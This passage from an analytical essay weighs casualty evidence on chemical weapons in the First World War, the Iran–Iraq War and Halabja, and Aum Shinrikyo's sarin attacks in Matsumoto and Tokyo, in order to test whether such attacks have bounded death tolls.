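Gas caused about 4 per cent of all casualties in the war on the highest count, which is 1.3 million gas casualties out of roughly 30 million dead and wounded. It caused about 1 per cent of deaths if it killed 90,000 people, and about 0.2 per cent on Jones's estimate. Fitzgerald writes that about 30 per cent of all war casualties were victims of gas, but this can't be right. The war would then have had only 4.3 million casualties, and Fitzgerald puts the dead alone at 9 to 10 million. The 30 per cent figure may come from the share among American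 casualties.

### Masks, training and medical care

The first British masks were cotton pads that soldiers soaked in chemicals and tied over their mouths. Cloth hoods followed, and in autumn 1916 the army began to issue the Small Box Respirator, a face mask with a hose to a separate filter. Within five months every British soldier at the front had one. After this, Germany stopped releasing gas from cylinders against British troops, but continued to do so against the French, whose masks were less reliable, for almost another year.

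Masks reduced the number of casualties much more clearly than the share of casualties who died. German gas clouds caused an average of 841 British casualties per attack in 1915 and 1916, while German projectors caused an average of 28 in 1917 and 1918. Masks don't explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of attack were different. But the share of British casualties who died fell only from 24 to 18 per cent. Gas could still kill soldiers whose masks failed or who put them on too late.

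The larger fall in the British death rate came with mustard gas. Zoghlami's figures imply about 160,500 British mustard gas casualties and 4,100 deaths, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Subtracting these from the official totals leaves about 20,500 casualties and 2,000 deaths from other gases, a rate of nearly 10 per cent. The overall rate was therefore low because the weapon had changed, as well as because protection had improved. Masks may also have made mustard gas less deadly by keeping it out of the lungs. In Armentières, 13 per cent of the civilian casualties died, about three times the share among soldiers in the first mustard gas bombardment, but many of the civilians were elderly and could not or would not leave the contaminated area.

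Training mattered because masks protected soldiers only while they wore them. In March 1918 a British medical officer, C. G. Douglas, collected statements from 384 mustard gas casualties. Nearly 15 per cent had not worn a mask at all during the shelling, and 44 per cent had taken theirs off at times. Some had little choice, such as officers giving orders and a doctor treating the wounded. The survey shows that even trained troops with good equipment sometimes failed to keep their masks on, which supports Fetter's expectation that civilians would do worse. Because it covered only casualties, it doesn't show how often this happened among soldiers in general.

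It is much harder to show how many lives doctors saved. They gave oxygen and rest to men with lung injuries, and washed mustard gas off the skin and eyes. The French army set up special ambulances and hospital services for gas cases, and officials credited better care with cutting its gas casualty rate from 6 per cent in 1917 to 2 per cent in summer 1918. But mustard gas arrived in the middle of this period and would have lowered the death rate anyway. The official British medical history concluded that oxygen and bloodletting might have saved a small fraction of those who would otherwise have died. Zoghlami notes that nobody has measured how much the British medical service contributed to the fall in deaths.

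Most of the work of treating gas casualties was getting survivors fit again. American soldiers spent an average of 60 days away from the front after chlorine poisoning and about 46 after phosgene or mustard gas. An army could therefore lose the equivalent of whole divisions to a gas that killed fewer than one in twenty of its victims.

### Illness after the armistice

The wartime totals leave out late deaths and give little information about how long survivors were ill. *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas* (Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, 1920) already described after-effects in patients, and *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* cites complications as late as forty years after exposure. Many former soldiers and gas factory workers had trouble breathing and could not work regularly. Albert Marshal, a British veteran, still itched every morning and evening about ninety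 years later. Others recovered better than expected. Sergeant Sawyer Spence, the worst mustard gas case that one Nottingham hospital had seen, went home within about three months and lived to 81.

Deaths years after exposure are difficult to attribute to gas. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, describes a study by Case and Lea of British veterans who received pensions for mustard gas poisoning. Twenty-nine of them died of lung cancer, about double the 14 expected from normal death rates. Case and Lea also studied men who had pensions for bronchitis and had not served abroad after mustard gas came into use. In that group, 29 died of lung cancer, against an expected 14.4. The researchers concluded that bronchitis had probably caused the excess in both groups.

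This weakens the case that brief exposure to mustard gas caused cancer directly. But almost all the gas pensioners had bronchitis, and the poisoning may have caused it in many of them. If so, the gas still caused some of the cancer deaths indirectly. The study can't be used to estimate the number of late deaths for the whole war, since pensioners were probably sicker than the average survivor.

Civilian victims are also hard to count. The official number of civilian gas casualties is about 5,200, but Fitzgerald considers the true number much higher, because gas often drifted into villages near the front where people had no masks or training. Gas also injured thousands of workers in the factories that made it and filled the shells, though these were accidents and not attack casualties.

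### A large total from many attacks

Britain, Germany and France made about 220 cloud attacks during the war, and the armies fired millions of gas shells. The gas clouds that hit British troops killed an average of 200 people per attack. At that rate, it would have taken 450 attacks to kill 90,000 people. The two deadliest single releases described here, at Ypres and Bolimów, each killed about a thousand soldiers, give or take a few hundred. Both hit troops with little or no protection, and the Ypres release used about 150 tonnes of chlorine.

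These tolls support the idea that there is a limit to the casualties from each release, but they do not show how high that limit would be in a city, where more people might be in the path of the gas. They also show that such a limit does little to restrict total casualties in a long campaign. The warring states produced more than 124,000 tons of gas, which killed fewer than one person per ton even on the highest count. They still kept expanding production, and by November 1918 the United States alone could make 1,600 tonnes a month. The armies still had gas when the armistice stopped the attacks.

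A small group could not repeat the gas war, which according to Fitzgerald employed more than 5,500 university-trained scientists and technicians and tens of thousands of factory workers. Even the single attack at Ypres relied on an army and a national chemical industry.

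## The Iran–Iraq War and Halabja

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, starting a war that lasted until August 1988. Beuttel (2018), in *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War (7)*, calls it the only twentieth-century war besides the First World War in which gas was in general use. Iran reported its first gas casualty in early 1981, and in August 1983 mustard gas and arsenic agents caused 318 Iranian casualties. Iraq began using nerve agents in 1984. United Nations experts examined patients in Iran on several visits between 1984 and 1988 and confirmed that Iraq was using both mustard gas and nerve agents. Their reports are good evidence that Iraq used chemical weapons, but the casualty totals for the war come from other sources and differ by a factor of five.

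### Iranian casualties

*Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a US intelligence paper published before the American invasion of Iraq, gives the lowest total. It seems to cover only the documented attacks it lists, and it notes that Kurdish villagers gave plausible accounts of others. *Iran Chemical Overview*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons threats, gives an Iranian estimate three times as high. *Long-term Health Outcomes Among Survivors Exposed to Sulfur Mustard in Iran* (Amini, Solaymani-Dodaran et al., 2020) gives the most detailed figure, using the register of the Iranian foundation that cares for war survivors.

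| Number | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 | US intelligence, 2002 | People killed or injured in documented attacks, including Kurds |
| 25,600 | Anthony Cordesman, a military analyst, cited by Beuttel | Iranian casualties up to April 1988 |
| Up to 45,000 | Cordesman, cited by Beuttel | Iranian casualties up to the ceasefire in August 1988 |
| More than 50,000 | CIA, 1991 | Iranian casualties, without civilians in border towns |
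| 60,000 | Iranian estimate, cited by NTI | Iranian casualties |
| 64,190 | Amini and colleagues | Registered survivors of chemical attacks |
| 100,000 | Iranian claim, cited by Beuttel | People wounded |

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts as a casualty. On six days in January and February 1986, Iran reportedly had 8,500 gas casualties, of whom 2,500 needed hospital treatment and 35 died. Counting only the hospital patients would give less than a third of that total. Counts of people exposed are broader still, and Iran said that a single attack in 1985 exposed 11,000 troops. Beuttel gives 100,000 both as the number Iran claimed were wounded and as an estimate of the soldiers exposed, so the highest total may include people who never fell ill.

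Estimates of deaths vary far more, from 260 to 25,000. The high figure comes from an Iranian official, who said in 1996 that gas had "martyred" 25,000 soldiers. Beuttel points out that 25,000 deaths among 45,000 casualties would be a death rate of 56 per cent, and suggests that somebody typed an extra zero. With 2,500 deaths, the rate would be about 6 per cent, close to the rate among gas casualties in the First World War. Beuttel also suspects that the low figure of 260 is missing a zero and should be 2,600, so the two estimates roughly agree only if both contain typing errors.

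Medical evidence is a better reason to reject the high figure. Of 400 gas casualties treated at a Tehran hospital in early 1986, 11 died. *Iraq-Iran chemical war* (2014), a review of 350 articles, reports a death rate of 2 to 3 per cent, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,800 deaths among 45,000 to 60,000 casualties. But hospital figures leave out men who died on the battlefield, and nerve agents can kill within minutes. Amini, Solaymani-dodaran and colleagues (2024), in *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent*, cite a study that found 2,000 immediate deaths from mustard gas and 3,500 from nerve agents.

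The most plausible toll is therefore between 1,000 and 6,000. The Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, reported in 2002 that nerve agents had killed 20,000 Iranian soldiers on the spot. That would be about nine deaths for each of the 2,205 nerve agent survivors on the Iranian register. People who recovered fully had less reason to register, but the ratio is still hard to believe.

Sources also disagree about the number of attacks. Beuttel counts 195, while *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* counts 387 against soldiers alone. Even if 6,000 people died, the average would be about 31 deaths per attack on the lower count and 16 on the higher one. Iran's army did not have enough protective equipment, and Beuttel writes that many soldiers became casualties because their beards kept their masks from sealing. Gas still caused only about 4 per cent of Iran's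 combat casualties, about the same share as in the First World War.

### Sardasht

On 28 June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped seven mustard gas bombs on Sardasht, a town of about 12,000 people in north-western Iran. Four exploded in the crowded centre. *Childhood physical abnormalities following paternal exposure to sulfur mustard gas in Iran* cites local records showing that about 8,025 people were exposed and about 4,500 were treated. The death toll is usually given as 130, including 109 civilians. This is about 3 per cent of those treated, similar to the rate among Iranian soldiers, although the people of Sardasht had no masks or protective clothing.

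Rabiee, Ghanei and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality rate of people exposed to Mustard Gas during Iran-Iraq war*, followed 1,203 registered survivors of the attack for 32 years, excluding anyone who died in the first 14 days. By March 2019, 148 of the survivors had died, compared with about 218 expected from death rates in the general Iranian population. Respiratory disease killed 26, compared with an expected 15, and survivors with severe lung damage died at more than twice the normal rate. Rabiee and colleagues conclude that exposure did not raise overall mortality in people who received special care, and they partly credit that care for the low number of deaths.

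The study records no deaths between the attack and the end of 1995, when about 36 would be normal. A flaw in the register is a more likely explanation than good medical care, which could not have prevented every death from accidents, cancer and old age among 1,200 people for eight years. The register probably includes mainly people who lived long enough to join it. From 2006 onwards, 118 survivors died, against about 120 expected. The study therefore gives good evidence that long-term survivors die at roughly the normal rate, but it can't show how many people died of their injuries in the first years.

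Sardasht also provides a check on the national register. Amini and colleagues think the number of people registered is probably close to the number exposed. Yet the 1,203 people in the Sardasht study are only 15 per cent of those exposed in the town, and about a quarter of those treated. If registration was similarly low elsewhere, the number exposed in the war was much higher than 64,190. Registration rates may have been higher among soldiers, whose units could vouch for them.

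The register may therefore miss civilians especially. *Iraq-Iran chemical war* says that most victims were civilians, including women and children, but 98 per cent of registered mustard gas survivors are men, with an average age of 23.5 at exposure. About two in five of the women come from Sardasht. Civilians may well have been a larger share of victims than the register suggests, but there is little evidence that they were the majority.

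### Illness decades later

Of 60,861 registered mustard gas survivors, 40 per cent had no lasting symptoms, 48 per cent had mild ones, and 12 per cent had moderate or severe ones. The last group, about 7,200 people, is larger than the highest plausible estimate of Iranian deaths from gas during the war.

| Organ | Any lasting damage | Moderate or severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 51% | 10.7% |
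| Eyes | 14% | 0.6% |
| Skin | 11% | 1.2% |

Doctors graded lung damage by how much air a person could blow out in one second. Mild damage meant more than 70 and up to 80 per cent of the normal amount, and severe damage meant half or less. Mustard gas can scar and narrow the small airways, and the damage tends to worsen with age. Eye injuries ranged from burning and blurred vision to clouding of the cornea. Skin injuries included scars, dryness and severe dermatitis.

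Some people became ill years after they seemed to have recovered. Magid Azam was a 16-year-old volunteer when Iraq gassed his unit in January 1987, and at first he had no apparent lasting injury. His health collapsed in 1995, and Beuttel reports that only a lung transplant could save his life.

It is hard to tell how common such delayed illness is. Among survivors who were not evacuated or admitted to hospital at the time, 83 per cent had lung damage, compared with 23 per cent of those who went to hospital. Amini and colleagues infer that lung disease often appeared later in people who had seemed well. But registration brought free health care, so people with no hospital record had little reason to register unless they later became ill. The 83 per cent figure is therefore probably much too high for lightly exposed people in general. By contrast, 494 of the 504 cases of severe lung damage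 were among those who went to hospital.

The evidence on cancer is also mixed. One study of 7,570 exposed Iranians, cited in the 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues, found about twice the normal risk. The Sardasht study found nine cancer deaths where 37 would be expected, but it had no cause of death for 72 of the 148 people who died, so it does not rule out an increase.

The 2024 paper covered 48,067 mustard gas survivors, of whom 4,342 had died by March 2019. Most of these deaths may have been unrelated to the gas. Amini and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,005 gas victims who died between 1986 and 2003, which attributed 12.1 per cent of the deaths to chemical agents. The same share of 4,342 would be about 525 people. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that late deaths add hundreds to Iran's toll rather than multiplying it.

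### The attack on Halabja

Halabja lies a few miles from the Iranian border. About 40,000 people normally lived there, but villagers displaced by the war had raised the population to 60,000 or more. In March 1988 the Iraqi army was besieging the headquarters of the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), a Kurdish rebel party, in a valley to the north-west. The PUK and Iranian forces attacked Halabja to draw Iraqi troops away from the siege, and by 15 March they held the town.

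Human Rights Watch's *First Anfal* reconstructs the attack on Halabja from captured Iraqi documents and interviews with survivors. On the morning of 16 March, Iraqi aircraft and artillery began attacking the town with conventional weapons, and most families went into air-raid shelters. At about three in the afternoon, people noticed a smell that many compared to apples or cucumbers. When they came out, they found bodies in the streets, in doorways and at the wheels of cars. Survivors walked towards Iran through freezing rain, and many children died on the way. The survivors' symptoms fitted both mustard gas and a nerve agent such as sarin.

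Most of the dead were civilians. The Kurdish fighters and Iranian soldiers had masks or protective clothing, and Hiltermann (2008) writes in *Halabja* that they suffered only minor losses. Some of them were on the hills outside the town, so equipment does not entirely explain the difference.

### How many died there

Nobody made an accurate count of the dead at Halabja. Survivors and soldiers quickly buried bodies in mass graves, and some bodies were still in the streets four months later. The usual range of 3,200 to 5,000 deaths combines two kinds of evidence.

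The lower number comes from Shorsh Resool, a Kurdish researcher who systematically interviewed survivors and collected the names of more than 3,200 victims. Human Rights Watch treats this figure as a minimum. Iranian forces also buried an estimated 3,000 victims at a settlement on the edge of town. Many of them must also be on Resool's list, but the estimate still supports a toll in the thousands. Other victims died on the road or in Iranian hospitals, so the total would be higher than the number in those graves.

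No comparable list supports the figure of 5,000. The Kurdish authorities use it officially, and Hiltermann describes it as the number generally reported. Press reports from the following years give tolls from 4,000 to 7,000, mostly citing Kurdish or Iranian sources, who had reasons to publicise the attack. But Resool's list is probably incomplete, especially since Halabja had at least 20,000 newcomers. A toll of 4,000 or 5,000 is therefore quite plausible, while 7,000 has little support. Conventional bombs also killed some people that day, and it is unclear how many of those deaths the totals include.

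Estimates of the number injured are less reliable than those of deaths. Beuttel gives 7,000, and an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, gives 10,000. According to *A study on long-term trauma-related mental health outcomes among Kurdish survivors*, the Kurdish ministry responsible for victims counts about 6,000 survivors. If 7,000 to 10,000 people were injured, between 24 and 42 per cent of all casualties died, compared with about 3 per cent at Sardasht. Nerve agents are one likely reason for the difference. Another may be that the Halabja totals leave out people with mild injuries.

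There is much stronger evidence about who carried out the attack than about the number of victims. Witnesses saw Iraqi markings on the low-flying aircraft, and an Iraqi security cable from the day of the attack called for "a firm escalation of military might and cruelty". But the American claim that Iran had also gassed the town caused enough confusion that the UN Security Council took two months to pass a resolution, which condemned both sides. Stephen Pelletiere, a former CIA analyst, later blamed Iran for most of the deaths, but Hiltermann notes that Pelletiere never produced evidence beyond the original speculation.

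Court rulings add to the evidence that Iraq gassed Kurdish civilians, but they mainly concern responsibility and do not provide an independent death toll. In 2007 an Iraqi tribunal convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin and the official in charge of the Kurdish region, of crimes in the Anfal campaign. An Iraqi court later convicted him over Halabja as well. Hiltermann thinks disputes about the tribunal's procedures damaged its credibility. A Dutch court convicted a businessman who had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme, and it ruled that the Anfal was genocide. An appeal court found too little evidence for the genocide ruling, according to *Al Anfal Campaign*.

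Many survivors remained ill, and they had less help than survivors in Iran. *Health perspectives among Halabja's civilian survivors of sulfur mustard exposure* (Moradi, Söderberg and colleagues, 2019) describes chronic breathing problems, eye disease and psychological distress, along with poor access to care. In 2006 townspeople destroyed the official monument to the attack. Hiltermann attributes their anger to a regional government that took foreign visitors to the graves but did little for the living. The relatively good survival in the Iranian studies may therefore not apply to Halabja.

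### The gas attacks of the Anfal

The Anfal operations against rural Kurds ran from February to September 1988. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) estimates that they killed 50,000 to 100,000 people. Kurdish officials put the number at 182,000. When Kurdish leaders raised that figure with al-Majid in 1991, he replied that the total could not have been more than 100,000. Government forces shot most of the victims after capturing them, and gas killed only a small share.

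Human Rights Watch's *Known Chemical Attacks in Iraqi Kurdistan, 1987-1988* lists forty attacks for which it found eyewitnesses. The deadliest were:

| Place | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halabja | 16 March 1988 | 3,200–5,000 |
| Sheikh Wasan and Balisan | 16 April 1987 | 225–400 |
| Goktapa | 3 May 1988 | 154–300 |
| Sayw Senan | 22 March 1988 | 78–87 |
| Wara | 15 May 1988 | 37 |

The figure for Sheikh Wasan and Balisan includes two busloads of men and boys who disappeared after security forces detained them, so the gas itself killed fewer people than that. All the attacks except Halabja add up to roughly 580 to 950 deaths, about 350 to 540 of them during the Anfal operations. This agrees with Hiltermann's statement that gas killed a few hundred people in the campaign. The true number is higher, because the list marks deaths as unknown for ten attacks and leaves out later deaths in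 the final phase.

The attack on Halabja came during the first Anfal operation, three days before the PUK headquarters fell, but it was not formally part of the Anfal. The campaign targeted the countryside, and Iraqi forces did not round up the people who fled Halabja as they did villagers elsewhere. Still, Hiltermann told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that the Anfal would never have succeeded without Halabja. News of the attack terrified people across the region, and the army then used gas at the start of later operations to drive villagers from their homes so that soldiers could capture them.

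A ceiling on casualties from the gas itself does not limit how many people an army can shoot once the gas has made them flee. The Iraqi government needed troops, camps and execution squads to kill tens of thousands of people this way, so the danger comes mainly from states.

### Whether Halabja marks a ceiling

Halabja had a high toll because a state air force made a sustained attack on a crowded town where almost nobody had protection. *The impact of sulfur mustard on quality of life and mental health* calls it unprecedented since the Second World War, a period that includes the 2013 attack on Ghouta. The Halabja toll is consistent with the Office of Technology Assessment's highest estimate for a sarin attack and with Macfarlane's limit.

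Halabja is only the largest case so far. Between 5 and 12 per cent of the town's people died, depending on which estimates of deaths and population are right. A larger attack, or one on a bigger city, could kill more people. Iraq was still using gas five months later, so it had not run out.

Halabja killed at least eight times as many people as the next deadliest attack on the list. When one attack is so much deadlier than the rest, its death toll is a poor guide to the highest possible, which is another reason not to treat the record as a limit. Part of the gap arose because most of the other targets were villages with far fewer people.

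The same list is more reassuring about small groups. Iraq had an air force, a large stockpile and years of practice, yet only one of its forty documented attacks on the Kurds killed more than 400 people. A group without these resources could kill far fewer people than Iraq could, although Halabja is little help in estimating how many fewer.

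## The sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had wealth, scientists and several years to prepare, but no army or air force. Its sarin attacks of 1994 and 1995 are therefore the main evidence of what a well-funded private group can do with chemical weapons. They killed 22 people, including two who died more than a decade later, and poisoned well over a thousand.

### Matsumoto, June 1994

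On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential neighbourhood of Matsumoto, a city north-west of Tokyo. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that the targets were three judges who lived there. The judges were hearing a property dispute against the sect, whose lawyers expected to lose. Seven people died at the time. Yanagisawa, Morita and Nakajima (2006), in *Sarin experiences in Japan*, report that four of them stopped breathing and died immediately. An eighth victim died in 2008, so older accounts give seven deaths and newer ones eight.

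*Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) puts the number poisoned at about 600, including rescue workers. That total probably combines the inpatients, outpatients, people who never sought care and seven dead in Stone's figures, which add up to 595.

Morita and colleagues, who worked from patients' medical findings, give 58 hospital admissions. *Unexpected nerve gas exposure in the city of Matsumoto*, which used hospital and fire service records, gives the same number. Olson's much higher figures of 500 people taken to hospital and about 200 staying at least one night are therefore probably wrong.

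A survey of the neighbourhood supports an estimate that several hundred people were poisoned in Matsumoto. For *Epidemiological Study of Sarin Poisoning in Matsumoto City, Japan* (1998), Nakajima, Ohta and colleagues sent questionnaires to all 2,052 people in an area of just under one square kilometre around the release. Of the 1,743 who answered, 471 had been poisoned. If the rate was the same among those who didn't answer, the total would be about 550, not counting rescuers from outside the area.

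*25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives the lowest figure for Matsumoto, 140 injured, based on criminal trial records. Prosecutors may have included only the injuries they could most easily prove, so this is a poor estimate of how many people fell ill.

Most of the injuries were mild, but some people were gravely ill. Suzuki, Kohno and colleagues (1997) report in *Eighteen cases exposed to sarin in Matsumoto, Japan* that 46 patients came to one hospital and doctors admitted 18, four of them in a critical condition.

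### Twelve, thirteen or fourteen deaths in Tokyo

On 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The trains were heading for Kasumigaseki, the district with most government ministries and the national police headquarters. According to Olson, Aum had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings, and it wanted to kill as many officers as possible. The attack affected 15 stations.

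The death tolls of 12, 13 and 14 differ mainly because they include deaths up to different dates. Yanagisawa and colleagues account for 12 deaths, two at stations and ten in hospitals between a few hours and three months later. The Japan Times (2020) reports that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996. If both are right, the thirteenth victim probably died between the summer of 1995 and the end of 1996, although officials may instead have been slow to recognise an earlier death.

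On 10 March 2020, Sachiko Asakawa became the fourteenth person to die from the Tokyo attack, after 25 years in bed with severe brain damage. *1995 Sarin Attack Survivor Asakawa Dies* (2020) attributes her death to brain damage from lack of oxygen, brought on by the poisoning.

The best total for deaths from the Tokyo attack is 14. The earlier count of 12, which leaves out survivors who died of their injuries years later, is fairer for comparisons with attacks such as Halabja, where nobody tracked such deaths. Some writers repeat the old number, and *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014), for example, still gives 12.

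### Why 5,500 hospital visits were not 5,500 serious injuries

The number of people injured in Tokyo varies much more than the number of deaths, because each source counts something different.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 3,800 | Olson | People injured, with no method given |
| 5,510 | Stone | Patients seen at hospitals and clinics |
| More than 5,800 | Public Security Intelligence Agency | Victims who received payments under a relief law |
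| 6,226 | Sugiyama and colleagues | Injury reports to the police |

Of the 5,510 patients Stone reports, only 54 (1 per cent) were severe or critical cases and 984 (18 per cent) were moderate. Byers gives 54 severe and 980 moderate cases, while *α-Linolenic Acid, A Nutraceutical with Pleiotropic Properties That Targets Endogenous Neuroprotective Pathways* gives 50 and 1,000. These look like rounded versions of the same count, so their agreement is little further evidence that the count is right.

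St. Luke's International Hospital, which saw about one in nine of the patients, shows what these categories meant in practice. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, in *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, report 641 patients on the day of the attack:

- Five arrived after their heart or breathing had stopped. Two died and three recovered completely.
- The hospital admitted 106 others with mild to moderate poisoning.
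- The remaining 530, or 83 per cent, had only mild symptoms and went home after six hours of observation.

Even patients admitted to hospital were not necessarily seriously injured. *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo* describes 110 admissions at one hospital, probably St. Luke's, with six patients in intensive care. Most of those admitted left within two days.

But Ohbu and colleagues found that almost all the patients at St. Luke's, including most of the mild ones, had constricted pupils, a sign of sarin poisoning that worry does not cause. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates, collected by Stone, that 74 to 85 per cent of Tokyo's patients were unaffected. Other hospitals may have seen more people who had not been exposed, but many of the nearly 4,500 patients with mild symptoms or none had probably breathed in a little sarin.

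The line between mild and moderate cases is also uncertain. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* found that two reports on St. Luke's defined the categories differently and that neither gave a standard reference for them. This matters less for the most severe cases, since doctors are unlikely to disagree about whether a patient's heart has stopped.

### Poisoned doctors and rescuers

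Some of the injured had come to help. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* describes a bystander in Tokyo who tried to resuscitate a victim, breathed in sarin and reached St. Luke's in cardiac arrest. The review counted 920 survivors treated at three hospitals on the day of the attack, of whom 164 (18 per cent) were medical staff or rescuers.

Sarin reached the hospitals on patients' bodies and clothes. *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995) covers 15 doctors at a Tokyo university hospital who tried to resuscitate two victims. Thirteen noticed symptoms while doing so, most often dim vision. Six received an antidote, and none of the 13 got worse afterwards. At St. Luke's, more than 20 per cent of the staff had physical symptoms.

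Counts of affected rescuers in Matsumoto differ because researchers looked for them in different ways. *Sarin poisoning of a rescue team in the Matsumoto sarin incident* (1997) used questionnaires and health examinations, and found symptoms in 18 of 52 rescuers. *Unexpected nerve gas exposure in the city of Matsumoto* used records, and found only eight mild cases among 95 rescuers and a doctor. Records would miss most of the 18, since only one was hospitalized and the rest never saw a doctor. All 18 had recovered within a year.

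This evidence fits the claim that a chemical release does not spread like an infection. In Matsumoto, rescuers who started work later were less likely to fall ill, and the poisoned doctors in Tokyo did not start a chain of further cases. Secondary exposure could still raise the death toll indirectly, because a hospital that loses a fifth of its staff during a larger attack may save fewer patients.

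### Symptoms years later

In early reports, Morita and colleagues found that almost all symptoms in Matsumoto disappeared quickly, and Ohbu and colleagues found that the physical signs in Tokyo went away within a few weeks. Later studies found more lasting illness.

The evidence from Matsumoto is easier to interpret than that from Tokyo, because researchers contacted everyone in the affected area and could compare victims with their neighbours. Three weeks after the attack, 129 people still had symptoms. *Sequelae of Sarin Toxicity at One and Three Years After Exposure* (Nakajima, Ohta and colleagues, 1999) found symptoms linked to sarin, such as fatigue and blurred vision, in 58 of 1,237 respondents after one year and 46 of 836 after three. Each figure is about 5 per cent of respondents, although many of them had never been poisoned. Almost all the symptoms were more common among people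 exposed to sarin, which suggests sarin caused at least some of them.

The share is far higher in the Tokyo survey by Sugiyama and colleagues, where 79 per cent of respondents had tired eyes five years after the attack and 78 per cent did after 14 years. Between 60 and 70 per cent had blurred vision, compared with 2.3 per cent of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey. These shares probably don't apply to all survivors because of who chose to reply. But even if nobody else had tired eyes, the 79 per cent of 431 respondents who had them in 2000, about 340 people, would be 5 per cent of all survivors.

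Estimates of psychological harm depend on how researchers measure it. Sugiyama and colleagues report a post-traumatic stress response in 35.1 per cent of respondents, while Yanagisawa and colleagues found post-traumatic stress disorder in under 8 per cent after five years. The higher figure comes from a screening questionnaire, which does not give a diagnosis. Sugiyama and colleagues also conclude that the risk did not fall over time, yet they report a rate of only 25.8 per cent after 14 years. Their model adjusts for age and sex, but the conclusion is still hard to reconcile with that drop.

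Some studies tested people directly instead of asking about symptoms. *Effects of Sarin on the Nervous System in Rescue Team Staff Members* (Nishiwaki, Maekawa and colleagues, 2001) compared 56 rescuers and police officers who had worked at the scene with 52 similar men who had not. About three years after the attack, the exposed men did worse at repeating numbers backwards, and the men with more exposure did worst. Traumatic stress did not explain the difference. But this was one clear result among many tests, and the group was small.

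Yokoyama's *東京地下鉄サリン事件による健康被害に関する研究の状況*, a review funded by Japan's health ministry, found 33 papers on the long-term effects of the Tokyo attack. Most covered few patients, and more than half focused on psychological harm. Yokoyama called for a large study. The evidence is enough to conclude that some hundreds of people had lasting symptoms, but not to determine how many of those symptoms came from sarin itself.

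### What Aum had to work with

One of Aum's leaders estimated that the sect was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. This may be an exaggeration, but Olson describes many sources of income, including donations, course fees, restaurants, a computer business and crime. The sect had perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, though most presumably had nothing to do with weapons. It had a laboratory for making toxins by 1990, so its weapons work lasted about five years.

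Aum was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, but most were young and inexperienced. It tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers. It made sarin, but its sarin and means of delivery were far worse than a state programme's.

Aum's biological weapons were even less effective. Olson describes several attempts to release botulinum toxin and anthrax between 1990 and 1995, and *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failures. Nobody reported any injuries, although Olson notes that doctors may have missed some cases or blamed them on something else. In 1993 Asahara, the sect's leader, took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire to learn about the Ebola virus and, if possible, bring back samples. Ebola is contagious, but the agents used in Aum's known attempts do not ordinarily spread from person to person.

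### How much the attacks prove

The attacks give some support to the view that chemical attacks by private groups have limited effects. Aum had far more money than most terrorist groups and spent years on its weapons, but it killed only eight people in Matsumoto and 14 in Tokyo. Both tolls are far below the Office of Technology Assessment's lowest estimate for a sarin attack, which is 60 deaths. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, a review of the medical literature, also concludes that terrorists' attempts to use chemical agents have had limited success.

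Good medical care reduced the number of deaths in Tokyo, but it is not the main reason the attack did not kill thousands. Yanagisawa and colleagues describe six patients whom doctors revived from cardiac arrest or from a coma with convulsions. Five recovered completely and one remained in a vegetative state. Even if all 54 severe and critical patients had died, the death toll would have been below 70. With worse care, the attack could have killed several times as many people as it did, but only a different or larger attack could have killed thousands.

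Olson writes that Aum had designed its main plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, close to what an army might use in battle. An accident shut the plant the summer before the Tokyo attack, and the threat of a police raid led Aum to attack before the plant was working again. Since deaths rise roughly in proportion to the amount released, the plant's planned output could have made much deadlier attacks possible.

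The plant is evidence more of Aum's ambition than of its ability. The sect never produced close to the planned amount, and it failed to hire the experts it wanted to restart the plant. Still, it might have succeeded with more time, and the police had already left it free to operate for nine months after Matsumoto. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for survivors and bereaved families, told ABC News that the Tokyo attack "could have been prevented" if investigators had linked Aum to its earlier crimes (*30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing, survivors and victims' families*). Within 48 hours of the Tokyo attack, police were raiding the sect's buildings across Japan, and they later arrested more than 200 key members.

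The harm also looks smaller when measured by deaths than by injuries. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* covers 779 attacks that killed 1,123 people and injured 9,061. The Tokyo attack caused about 1 per cent of those deaths but about 61 per cent of the injuries (5,500). The three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical, and no other attack had more than 200 casualties. Most of the Tokyo injuries were mild, but the 1,038 moderate, severe and critical cases alone far exceed 200.

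Aum's releases are also not independent tests, because the same organisation made them all with the same limited expertise. They show that money and science graduates do not guarantee mass deaths, which supports the bounded-harm argument. They are much weaker evidence about a group that had more experienced chemists or got the missing expertise elsewhere, possibly from an AI model.

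## The Syrian civil war

Unlike Aum, a private group with a limited supply of sarin, the Syrian government had a military stockpile, and it carried out hundreds of chemical attacks during the civil war that began in 2011. Most of these attacks killed few people or nobody, and most of the deaths occurred on one night in August 2013.

### Two counts of the attacks

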